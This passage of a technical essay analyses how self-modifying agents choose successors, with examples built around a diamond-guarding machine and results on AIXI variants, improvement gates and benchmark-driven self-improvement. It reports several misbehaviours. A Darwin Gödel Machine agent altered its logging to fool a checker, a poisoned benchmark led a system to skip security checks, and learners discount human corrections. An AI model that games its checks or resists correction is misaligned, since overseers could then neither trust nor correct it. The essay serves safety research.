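An action can therefore be evidence about things it doesn't affect. Suppose the diamond machine doesn't know whether its vault is in a safe district, where the chance of a theft is 0.02, or a dangerous one, where it is 0.18. It considers the two equally likely, so the overall chance is still 0.1. Under its hypotheses, it will build B, the successor with the better camera, with probability 0.9 in a dangerous district and 0.1 in a safe one, and otherwise it will build A.

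| How the machine updates | Chance of theft if it builds A | Chance of theft if it builds B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On percepts only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.954 | 0.977 |
| On its own action as well | 0.036 | 0.164 | 0.971 | 0.964 |

The second machine builds A, because building B would be bad news about the district. Yet B is the better choice in both districts, and a machine that knew which one it was in would build it. (Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture of the same hypotheses that updates their weights on percepts alone. It would choose B.)

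Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn an extremely simple environment, in which each reward is a copy of the action before it. AIXI's mixture learns this pattern whatever the agent does. But for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never consistently gives a high probability to the next reward matching the action, and the probability it gives to the whole run of rewards falls towards zero.

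The proof relies on an adversary who fools the mixture with a sequence that no program can generate. In practice joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would ever produce such a sequence. So they have shown that joint AIXI lacks a guarantee that AIXI has, which is weaker than showing that it behaves badly. Their theorems are also about prediction, and don't cover whether an agent might damage its own hardware or build a bad successor.

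Rescaling the mixture's probabilities removes part of the problem. The mixture can leave some probability unassigned, as in the example of the world that might stop sending percepts. Rescaling at each step makes the probabilities add up to 1, so 0.5 and 0.2 would become about 0.71 and 0.29. The predictions then converge in any deterministic environment that a program can compute, even if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this also holds in environments that involve chance, such as one with a camera that is right 90% of the time, but the question is open.

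### Why AIXI's worlds leave out AIXI

Joint AIXI has no guarantee about its own actions because its hypotheses don't include an agent like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in AIXI. AIXI considers only worlds whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that rise towards the true value. AIXI's own choices are too hard to compute for this, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI.

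If AIXI builds a copy of itself, its prior has given the true world a probability of zero. The usual theorem that its predictions will become accurate then does not apply, because that theorem requires the prior to give the true world a positive probability (a *grain of truth*).

Adding the missing agent by hand doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues consider two players who each try to predict the other. If player 2 adds player 1's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. Player 1 must then add that new policy, which may change player 1's best policy, and so on. Ending the regress requires a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents that are optimal given that set.

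Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano provided the main tool for this in 2015, the *reflective oracle*. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability above p?" about programs that can consult the same oracle.

A reflective oracle avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the threshold p. A program could ask whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering "no" fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so a random answer is allowed.

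*Reflective AIXI* considers worlds that programs with such an oracle can generate, and it can itself run on a machine with that oracle. Its hypotheses therefore include worlds containing agents as capable as itself, so a predecessor of this type could evaluate an equally capable successor. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach and suggest that people underappreciate it. One reason they give is that an ordinary program can approximate a suitable oracle, and therefore the agent, more closely the longer it runs.

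Their main reservation is that reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement. An agent that already has all the computing power it could use has no reason to want a faster successor, whereas most real agents would build a successor because it is faster.

Wyeth and Hutter also assess two other repairs. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and it works well only if its actual policy is among those it considers, which reflective oracles can ensure. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a much more radical model, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the computer that runs the universe, so rewriting the agent is like any other change to the tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful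 theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

### Predicting one's own actions

Meulemans and colleagues design an agent whose hypotheses are whole *universes*. Like joint AIXI's hypotheses, each universe gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts, but oracles ensure that the hypothesis class includes universes containing the agent itself. The agent's weighted average over universes, ρ, consists of a self-model, ρ(a | h), which predicts the agent's next action, and an environment model, ρ(e | h, a), which predicts the percept that follows.

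(Besides reflective oracles, Meulemans and colleagues construct an oracle that answers questions about ρ itself. All agents that use it must share one prior, and they can ask it only a limited number of questions per action.)

The agent can choose actions in two ways. A full planner sets the self-model aside and searches for the policy that would earn the most reward if it picked every later action. A one-step planner compares only the next actions, and uses the self-model to predict what it will do after that:

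$$Q_\rho(h,a)=E_\rho\big[(1-\gamma)\,r(e)+\gamma\,V_\rho(h,a,e)\big]$$

Here r(e) is the reward in the next percept, γ is the discount factor, and V_ρ is the discounted reward that ρ predicts from then on.

The two planners value a change of successor differently. Suppose we replace the reward with the diamond machine's estimate of U, and one available action installs D, which does nothing all night. The full planner calculates as if it will still choose the later actions, so it values D at 0.954, as the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues did. The one-step planner can predict what D will do, so it gives D the realistic value of 0.9.

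The one-step planner depends on its self-model being right about a successor it has never seen in action. It can also fail because it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents don't always converge to the best policy by their own beliefs, even when those beliefs include the true universe. Planning further and further ahead over time avoids this problem.

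Like joint AIXI, these agents treat their own actions as evidence, which Meulemans and colleagues defend. If two copies of a machine guard two vaults, what one does is good evidence about what the other will do, and an agent that ignored it would predict less accurately. But an agent can also take any departure from its current policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. It will then never depart from the policy, and so never discover its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy there are beliefs under which that policy is the agent's best response. A predecessor with such beliefs could keep building copies of itself, however good B's camera was.

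Embeddedness also changes what it means for a prior to be accurate. The true universe consists of the true environment and the agent's actual policy, which depends on the agent's prior and how it plans. If the predecessor builds E, which starts the night expecting a theft with probability 0.7, the vault will be locked by morning because of that belief. Changing the successor's prior therefore changes the universe that the prior is about, but not how often thieves come.

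The reward is still a function of percepts, so these agents have the same reason as AIXI to tamper with their sensors. Mennen's remedy, which applies the utility function U to the world program, should work here too, but U would then have to score programs that contain the agent.

### Options in place of sensors

The models so far all start with a list of actions and percepts. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), a set of slides, starts with a table instead. Its rows are the options open to the agent, its columns are the ways the environment might be, and each entry is the world that results. Formally, a *Cartesian frame* over a set of worlds W consists of a set of options A, a set of environments E, and a function that assigns a world a · e to each pair of an option a in A and an environment e in E.

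Each entry in the diamond machine's table gives the camera's reading and the state of the vault, and its column gives the state of the rest of the world.

| Option | Thief, camera right | Thief, camera wrong | No thief, camera right | No thief, camera wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lock down | alarm, locked | quiet, locked | quiet, locked | alarm, locked |
| Do nothing | alarm, open | quiet, open | quiet, open | alarm, open |
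| Lock down on "alarm" | alarm, locked | quiet, open | quiet, open | alarm, locked |
| Lock down on "quiet" | alarm, open | quiet, locked | quiet, locked | alarm, open |
| Build C | quiet, open | quiet, open | quiet, open | quiet, open |

An *observable* is a set of worlds S that the agent can make its choices depend on. For any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent must have an option a that gives the same result as a₀ inside S and the same result as a₁ outside it:

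$$a\cdot e\in S\Rightarrow a\cdot e=a_0\cdot e,\qquad a\cdot e\notin S\Rightarrow a\cdot e=a_1\cdot e\qquad\text{for every } e$$

With only the first four rows, "the camera reads alarm" is observable, because the machine can combine any response to an alarm with any response to a quiet reading. "There is a thief" is not observable, because to lock down exactly when there is a thief, the machine would need a row that is locked in the first two columns and open in the last two, and it has none. The table therefore expresses partial observability through missing options, and nobody has to specify which part of the machine is the sensor.

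Garrabrant proves that if S is observable, each column must lie entirely inside S or entirely outside it. With the fifth row added, the first column contains worlds with an alarm and one without, so the reading is no longer observable. More generally, if an agent can both guarantee a property and observe it, every world in the table must have that property, so a machine that can make its camera show "quiet" can't also treat "quiet" as an observation.

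A frame can represent a change of successor as a commitment. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, define committing as restricting the agent to some of its rows, and suggest using this to model the same agent before and after it commits. If the predecessor rules out building C, the reading becomes observable again. If the predecessor hands over to D, only the second row remains.

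D then counts as observing everything, including whether there is a thief, even though it ignores the camera, because an agent with only one option satisfies the definition trivially. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, a longer post on the theory, accepts this result because the theory replaces inputs with the question "What can I condition my choices on?" The definition is reasonable, but an agent with more observables isn't necessarily better informed.

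A frame doesn't include utility, but one can add U by replacing each world with its score, which turns the table into a grid of numbers like the one for the original diamond problem. Expected utility also requires probabilities for the columns, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave their interaction with the rest of the theory to future work. A frame also starts from the agent's freedom to choose, so it doesn't explain how a deterministic program can have options.

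### Which programs the world runs

Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) tries to place the agent's program inside a physical world. Wyeth and Hutter consider it too far from AIXI to cover in their paper. In this theory, a hypothesis concerns both the physical world and the outputs of programs, because an agent can be uncertain about either. From such a hypothesis, the theory derives which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different output from that program would have made the world different.

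"Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, which the agent judges by the worst case. The agent tries to minimise a *loss*, the reverse of a utility, which depends on the physical world and on which programs that world runs, including the agent's own. If the agent has seen an alarm, the world is running the agent's program on a history that includes an alarm, so percepts don't arrive from outside.

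A handover is then an ordinary event in which the world stops running one program and starts running another. A goal about programs may also survive a change of physical theory more easily than a goal about a diamond, because a program is defined the same way under any physical theory. However, Kosoy's theory restricts what the agent can want. Under her monotonicity principle, running an additional program can never by itself increase the loss. A designer therefore couldn't directly penalise running C, only its consequences.

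### What happens to a fixed U

The models differ in how much of this they can express.

| Model | What utility ranges over | Where sense data enter | Whether it can express a change of successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Rewards in percepts | Through a fixed channel | Only if a world program can simulate the successor, which excludes a copy of AIXI |
| Joint AIXI | Rewards in percepts | In one sequence with the actions | As a new pattern in later actions, but not those of another joint AIXI |
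| Reflective AIXI | Rewards in percepts | Through a fixed channel | Yes, including a successor as capable as itself |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Rewards in percepts | In one sequence with the actions | Yes, but only a planner that uses its self-model takes it into account |
| Cartesian frames | Worlds, once someone adds a utility function | Derived from the available options | As a commitment to fewer options |
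| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | The physical world and the programs it runs | As inputs to the agent's program | As a change in which programs run |

A function over worlds can remain well defined when those worlds contain the machine that evaluates it. The machine's circuits and the numbers in its memory are facts about the world, and U can depend on them or not. For H, U depends only on the condition of the diamond in the morning, whether or not the diamond was used as a heat sink overnight.

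The evaluator's estimate is less reliable. Suppose a function V is 1 if, in the morning, the machine's memory holds an estimate of V below one half, and 0 otherwise. V has a definite value in every world, but any estimate in the machine's memory puts it on the wrong side of one half. If the machine writes down 0.3, V is 1, and if it writes down 0.7, V is 0.

A reflective oracle can restore a consistent expectation. The machine asks the oracle whether the expected value of V is above one half, then writes 0.7 if the answer is yes and 0.3 if it is no. The oracle answers at random, and the expected value is exactly one half. U doesn't cause this difficulty, because it doesn't refer to anyone's estimate of U.

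Even for the diamond, a fixed U doesn't determine which worlds the predecessor should compare. The full planner overvalued D because it allowed itself the option "install D, then lock down on an alarm", which is impossible because D never locks down. Garrabrant and colleagues define an operation, *externalising*, that moves some of an agent's choices into its environment. If the predecessor externalises the night's decisions, it has to predict what D will do, and the error disappears. U gives each outcome the same score in both calculations, so besides U the predecessor needs a correct account of which later decisions are still its own.

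## What "better" means without an external evaluator

The predecessor has ranked its candidates by expected U, using its own probabilities and predictions of what each one will do. It puts B, which has the better camera, first, then A, an exact copy of the predecessor, then C, which mistakes a picture for a view of the vault. The diamond machine has no *external evaluator*, which is a judge outside the agent, such as a test suite or a person, whose verdict settles which successor is better. Without one, "better" can mean several things, and these meanings rank A, B and C differently.

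### The outcome and two expectations

The most obvious standard is the value U actually takes. If the errors of the two cameras are independent, the probability that no thief comes and neither A's camera nor B's gives an alarm is about 0.80. On such a night all three successors do nothing, and U is 1 whichever is in charge. Even somebody who knows everything that happened therefore can't rank the successors by the outcome.

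On other nights, a successor that was a poor choice can do well. B does better than A with probability 0.099 and worse with probability 0.009. C never locks down, so it gets the highest possible utility on the nine nights in ten without a thief, and someone who judged it by a single night would usually find nothing wrong with it. An observer who could see how A and B would each have done on the same nights would need about 75 nights before their average difference reached twice its standard error. The predecessor can't make this comparison, because it never observes U and installs only one of them.

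The predecessor can calculate each candidate's expected U from its own probabilities before handing over, without knowing the outcome. The expected U is 0.977 for B, 0.954 for A and 0.9 for C. But these figures are only as accurate as the predecessor's probabilities. If thieves really came on one night in a thousand, C would do best in the long run, with an average utility of 0.999 to B's 0.998, and the predecessor would have chosen the second-best candidate despite calculating correctly.

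Ranking successors by their own expectations gives another order. Before the night, C rates itself at 0.954, as A does, because it believes it has A's camera. During the night it reports 0.988, which is higher than B's average. This standard is useful when the successor knows something the predecessor doesn't, as G did about replicas, but C ranks ahead only because it is wrong about its camera.

### Proofs, tests and averages over many worlds

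The predecessor could also demand a proof, as a Gödel machine would. It could prove that B has a higher expected U than A, but not that B will do better tonight, because that outcome is uncertain.

A test replaces the real night with practice nights. If the tester never stages a theft, the expected scores are a perfect 1 for C, 0.998 for B and 0.98 for A. If it stages thefts on half the nights, they are 0.895 for B, 0.85 for A and 0.5 for C. The tester can score these nights because it knows when it has sent a thief. The predecessor could run such a test itself if it had a second vault, but it would have to rely on its own beliefs about how closely the practice nights resemble the real one.

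One can also ask how well an agent does on average over a huge class of environments. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made this their formal definition of machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

where μ runs over all computable environments, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and V is the total reward that π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. As in AIXI's prior, simple environments count for more.

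The measure can't distinguish A, B and C because it scores policies and treats a camera as part of the environment, and all three follow the same policy of locking down on "alarm". It also adds up rewards, which are percepts. To rank the three by how well they guard diamonds, one has to replace the rewards with U and count the camera as part of the successor.

The ranking then depends on the weights. In a class of just two environments, a vault that no thief ever visits and one that a thief visits every night, equal weights put B first and C last. But if the shortest program for the second vault is ten bits longer, that vault counts for 1/1,024 as much as the first. C then averages 0.999, B 0.998 and A 0.980. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's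 razor behind these weights. The example supports the criticism, since a world without thieves may be easier to describe, but being easier to describe doesn't make the diamond safer. A predecessor with AIXI's prior starts from similar weights but drops the worlds that its history has ruled out. The Legg–Hutter measure keeps them all because it is meant to measure general ability, not fitness for one vault.

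No program can calculate the universal intelligence measure exactly. It is only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*).

In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers use a rival standard that doesn't require weights. They define an agent's loss in an environment as the gap between its score and the best score any agent under consideration gets there, and look for the agent whose largest loss is smallest. In the two vaults, the largest loss is 0.002 for B, 0.072 for A and 0.792 for C, so B is the best of the three by this standard, however rare thieves are.

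| Standard | Order of A, B and C | Can the predecessor apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| U in the actual world | All equal on about 80% of nights | No, someone has to see into the vault |
| Predecessor's expected U | B, A, C | Yes, before the handover |
| Successor's own estimate, on average | C, B, A | Yes, if it can predict the estimates |
| Legg–Hutter average | All equal, or dependent on the weights if cameras count | Only approximately |
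| Largest loss | B, A, C | Yes, for a given list of environments |
| Proof of higher expected U | B, A, C | Yes, relative to its axioms |
| Test score | Depends on how many thefts the tester stages | Only on tests whose answers it knows |

### No gate is always right

In their work on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent knows what its changes to itself will do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) asks whether any program could judge such changes reliably.

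In this model, agents are programs, and J(p) is the true score of program p, which may be impossible to compute. A *gate* V(p, q) is a program that always halts and decides whether q should replace p. The gate is *sound* if it approves q only when J(q) > J(p), and *complete* if it approves every such q. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that approves everything is complete, but no gate has both (Theorem 1).

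The proof uses a simple score, J(p), which is 1 if p halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

1. Suppose that V is sound and complete, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. Write a program q that calculates V(p, q). If V approves q, then q outputs 0. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1.
3. To do this, q needs access to its own code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.
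4. If V approves q, then J(q) = 0. V has approved something that is not an improvement, so it isn't sound.
5. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1. V has rejected an improvement, so it isn't complete.

In the vault example, suppose a candidate successor q contains a copy of its predecessor's selection procedure. If the procedure selected q, q would open the door to the thief. Otherwise, q would guard the diamond perfectly. The candidate is therefore bad if the procedure selects it and good if the procedure rejects it.

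The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, not how its code is written, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs do. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats a given gate.

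By Theorem 2, a gate cannot succeed even if it has to find only one improvement instead of judging every candidate. A *searcher* receives p and the code of a generator that lists candidates. It must return an improvement from the list whenever there is one, and never anything else. Let the generator's first candidate q run the searcher on this same list, then output 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 if it doesn't. Every other candidate is a copy of p. If the searcher returns q, it has returned a candidate that is not an improvement, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

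A gate that flips coins does no better, even if we allow it to be wrong a third of the time, because an ordinary program could try every sequence of flips and take the majority verdict. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for anyone to write q, but q still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't a program.

A gate can remain sound by requiring a proof of every improvement, as the Gödel machine does, but Moser and colleagues show that it then misses infinitely many true improvements. This is because a program can list every improvement provable in a given system, but no program can list every true one.

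### Why an agent can still rely on expectations

The predecessor chooses the candidate with the highest expected U by its own probabilities, which doesn't require a sound and complete gate. That candidate is B, but A will occasionally do better, so choosing B doesn't guarantee the higher true score.

This reply is incomplete. Expected U also depends only on what a program does, so Theorem 1 applies to it, and no program can correctly compare the expected U of every pair of programs. The agent has to restrict the comparison in some way.

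Moser and colleagues describe restrictions that are enough to make a candidate's expected score a finite sum. The agent has finitely many actions and percepts, the task lasts a fixed number of steps, and all probabilities and rewards are fractions that a program can calculate. Each candidate has a limited time to think at each step, after which it must take a default action. The diamond problem meets these conditions, and the sum for A has only four terms. N, the candidate that studies a picture for an hour, also meets them if the limit is an hour, but its sum has far too many terms for the predecessor to work out by morning.

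If the probabilities are arbitrary real numbers, a program can't always determine whether two expected scores are equal. It can instead approve a candidate only when its estimates show a clear gap. The expected scores of A and B differ by 0.0234, so estimates within 0.01 of the true values are enough to separate them.

The troublesome candidate q also matters less to an agent that chooses by expected utility. The predecessor asks what would happen if it built q. In that case it would have selected q, so q would open the door. Selecting q therefore has a low expected utility, and the predecessor should reject it. By the standard of Theorem 1 it has then missed an improvement, but only because q would have guarded the vault well if somebody else had installed it against the predecessor's judgement. The predecessor could never have obtained this benefit by selecting q. (It does have to understand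 q well enough to see that q's behaviour depends on the decision.)

### A score that rises while the agent gets worse

Limits on testing also restore a gate's guarantees, but for a different score. Suppose the bounded score J_T counts only correct outputs produced within T steps, and the searcher considers a fixed number of candidates, each generated under a time limit. The searcher can then run every candidate and return the first that beats p. By Theorem 3, it returns only candidates that raise J_T, and it finds one whenever the list contains one and the generator keeps to its time limit. The trick with q no longer works, because q would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so q times out and scores 0.

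However, J_T is not J. In Proposition 2, Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
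| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each new version completes one task faster but stops attempting another. The gate measures the gain but not the loss, because the earlier version's correct answer to the abandoned task came after the time limit. This can happen even if no candidate has any information about the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

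An agent that maximised the expected true score would reject all three updates if its model predicted the slow answers. Evaluating J_T more accurately would not help, since the gate in this example already evaluates it perfectly.

### Systems that select by benchmark

The self-improving systems that researchers have built mostly rely on test scores. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial, so their system tries changes out. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The language model stays fixed, but the agent can rewrite the rest of itself, including its tools and its way of working.

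Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child takes a coding benchmark. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

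A low score doesn't remove an agent from the archive, but it makes the agent less likely to have descendants. Because full tests are expensive, each child first attempts 10 tasks. Children that can still edit code attempt 50 more, and on one benchmark the strongest are tested on 200 in total.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two weakened versions of the system did worse. One always used the original agent to write the changes, and its gains soon tapered off. The other kept only the latest working agent, so a bad change made later progress harder. The archive helped because some improved agents descended from agents that had scored below their parents.

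The gains went beyond memorising one benchmark. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, and the agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench. The best SWE-bench agent also did much better than the original with a different language model. But the score rose more on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%, than on the full benchmark. This is to be expected when a search favours agents that do well on a small sample, since some of them will have been lucky.

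Zhang and colleagues say their key assumption is that higher benchmark scores indicate better coding, and that better coding makes an agent better at modifying itself. This is plausible when the job is to write code, but coding scores would give the diamond machine little evidence about which successor would look after a diamond. The benchmark is also an external evaluator in the strict sense, because the agents can't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

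In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to reduce a fault in which the language model's output falsely indicated that it had used a tool. A checker looked for traces of this in the agent's logs and gave a score of up to 2. One agent reached 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another reached 2.0 after two modifications, but the fault remained. It had changed its logging so that the checker no longer found the traces, even though its instructions prohibited this. The checker's code was hidden from the agents, and the researchers found that such cases were more frequent when it was visible. As with C's picture over the lens, the measure improved without any improvement in what it was supposed to measure.

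Related systems use the scores differently or let the agent rewrite more. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as guiding its search by a measure for a whole *clade*, an agent together with its descendants. This is closer to the Gödel machine's criterion, which also counts the value of later rewrites. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents also make the procedure for modifying the agent editable. Neither change gives the agent a goal about the world, because people still choose the tasks and the scores.

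An editable procedure also makes it easier for a fault to spread. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno put misleading tasks into the benchmark that Hyperagents used. The part of the system that writes improvements added a standing instruction to skip a security check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks outside the benchmark. Further rounds on a clean benchmark did not remove the problem.

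### Changes that pay now and damage learning later

A successor can perform well now but be unable to learn what it will need later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the *utility–learning tension*. Their agent changes itself whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, judged on the limited evidence it has. Such a change can weaken the conditions that make learning from examples reliable.

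Suppose the diamond machine predicts thefts from the evening temperature. It has records of 20 nights, each with a different temperature, and it uses a polynomial that is positive when it predicts a theft and negative when it doesn't. If the machine keeps raising the degree because each increase improves the fit, the polynomial will match all 20 nights by degree 19. But a polynomial of degree 19 could match any pattern of thefts on those nights, so the perfect fit is no evidence that it will be right about the next night.

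Learning theory measures this flexibility by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d used in this way, it is d + 1. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner with enough examples can get close to the best rule in the family with high probability, and the same number of examples is enough whatever process produces the data. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the combined set of all the rules it could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each family separately is not enough, since the combined set can still be too flexible.

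They propose accepting a change only if it passes two gates. The new rules must stay within a family whose flexibility was capped in advance, and the error on separate validation data must fall by a sufficient margin:

$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})\;\le\;\hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-(2\varepsilon_V+\tau)$$

Here R̂_V is the measured error rate, h_old and h_new are the rules before and after the change, and ε_V is the largest likely gap between the measured and true error rates of any rule in the capped family. Each of the two measurements could be off by ε_V, so the term 2ε_V covers the worst case, and the true error falls by at least τ. If the error starts at 0.20, the best rule in the family has an error of 0.05 and τ is 0.01, the agent can accept at most 15 changes.

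The gates protect learning only if the agent can't weaken them. Wang and colleagues say the agent must either leave the gates unchanged or apply the same cap to any change it makes to them. They don't claim to have solved the resulting regress.

The theory assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, which rarely holds for an agent acting in the world. Its guarantee also covers the worst case, and very flexible models often learn well in practice. The result in which an agent destroys its own ability to learn depends on a utility function that directly rewards flexibility. The tension arises because the agent considers only immediate utility. A predecessor that calculated expected U over many years would rate a successor lower if it couldn't learn, as it did when it preferred the version of E that could correct its prior.

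In a follow-up, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply the idea to human correction. They imagine a learner that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, but gradually gives the corrections less weight. It may still perform well, and tests of its present behaviour would not reveal the change. They therefore want evaluators to check whether a successor remains *teachable*, meaning that new information from people can still change its general behaviour. A realistic agent would resist corrections that led it away from U.

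### People as evaluators

Pu and colleagues find that evaluations of systems that revise their own improvement procedures still focus more on gains in capability than on whether constraints survive and people can intervene. They cite work in which the score used to accept updates rose while correctness by an outside measure fell. When a system can also revise the criteria, the score may rise only because it now measures something else. They recommend independently evaluating and comparing successive versions over a long period.

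This requires an evaluator that can understand what the successors do. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about where a long series of self-improvements would lead. When a working group he took part in tried to list the conditions under which such a process should go ahead, the suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to understanding in depth how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. He thinks they varied so much because people imagined different outcomes: a stronger version of today's AI, an AI that runs factories but reasons in ways we can follow, or one that conceives of the world in a fundamentally different way.

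In the last case, Conitzer doubts that people could give useful feedback even if the AI asked for it. He compares this to asking your dog whether you should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can tell you whether it wants dinner, but even after the move it won't know what the alternative was. Likewise, a person could tell a successor whether the diamond looks safe, but might not be able to judge a plan expressed in concepts no person has.

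Some researchers hope that AI systems could do alignment work instead. Conitzer replies that people would still have to get the first such system right, and he doubts they could do this well without better understanding the scenarios that worry them.

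## When the description explains anything

An observer who watches the diamond machine build B could report that it is optimising U. Whether this is a fair description depends on what would have made it false. If the observer could have given the same kind of report about any successor by naming a different utility function, the report doesn't explain why the machine built B.

### A utility function for every policy

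Everitt and colleagues show how to write such a function for an agent that can't modify itself. For any policy π, let

$$u^{\pi}(h,a,x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where h is the history, a the action that follows it and x the next percept. The function pays 1 whenever the last action matches π, so an agent that follows π gets the highest possible utility at every step. Everitt and colleagues use this construction to show that an agent that can choose its next utility function can bring about any policy. But it is also an objection to the as-if claim, because it applies equally to the perverse policy of locking down on "quiet" and doing nothing on "alarm".

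The constant function 1, which D has, fits even more behaviour. It gives every action the same value, so all behaviour, including flipping coins, maximises it.

Neither function is informative. An observer can derive every action from u^π but must already know the policy to write it, while the constant function can be written without knowing the policy but yields no predictions. U, which consists of three numbers, falls between them. Together with a prior, it ranks policies that nobody has tried, but it leaves some ties, such as the one between A and the two-line box. Simple functions of world states typically leave ties because they give many courses of events the same score. A complicated function of actions and percepts can give each course of events a different score, and so determine every action.

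### What limits on U rule out

Since u^π takes actions as input, an obvious remedy is to allow only functions of world states. This rules out some behaviour. Suppose a machine moves the diamond from one shelf to another every hour, although it could leave it in place. If its utility each hour depends only on which shelf the diamond is on, it should leave the diamond on the shelf that scores higher, and if the shelves score the same, moving it achieves nothing, so no such function explains why the machine keeps moving it.

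But an embedded agent's actions are themselves events in the world. If the world state includes a record of earlier states, a function can reward the alternation between shelves. Even without such a record, actions can leave traces, as a lockdown does when it scratches the diamond. As a result, each of the four policies in the original problem is the best one for some function of the diamond's condition in the morning:

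| Policy | Unscratched | Scratched | Stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock down on "alarm" | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always lock down | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lock down on "quiet" | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The last row describes a machine whose utility is highest when the diamond is stolen. It leaves the vault open after an alarm, when there is an even chance of a thief, and accepts a scratch instead after "quiet", when a theft is unlikely.

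Restricting the function to world states therefore doesn't rule out any policy for this one night, but it does add predictions about other situations. The function in the last row implies that the machine would open the door to a thief if it could, whereas u^π implies nothing about doors until somebody observes what the machine does with one.

Another remedy is to allow only simple utility functions. If the responses of N, the candidate with the million-pixel camera, fit U, then three numbers and a model of the vault explain far more behaviour than anyone could list. The two-line box's code is already shorter than a description of U and the prior, so using them to describe the box doesn't shorten the explanation.

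### True, useful or empty

On one view, the description is literally true of the predecessor because its program contains U and computes with it. The triviality objection doesn't apply to this claim, because a function can fit a machine's behaviour without being in its memory. The claim can also be tested. If somebody changes the value of a scratched diamond from 0.8 to 0.4, the machine should stop locking down on alarms. The same test can't be run on the box, because it contains no such number.

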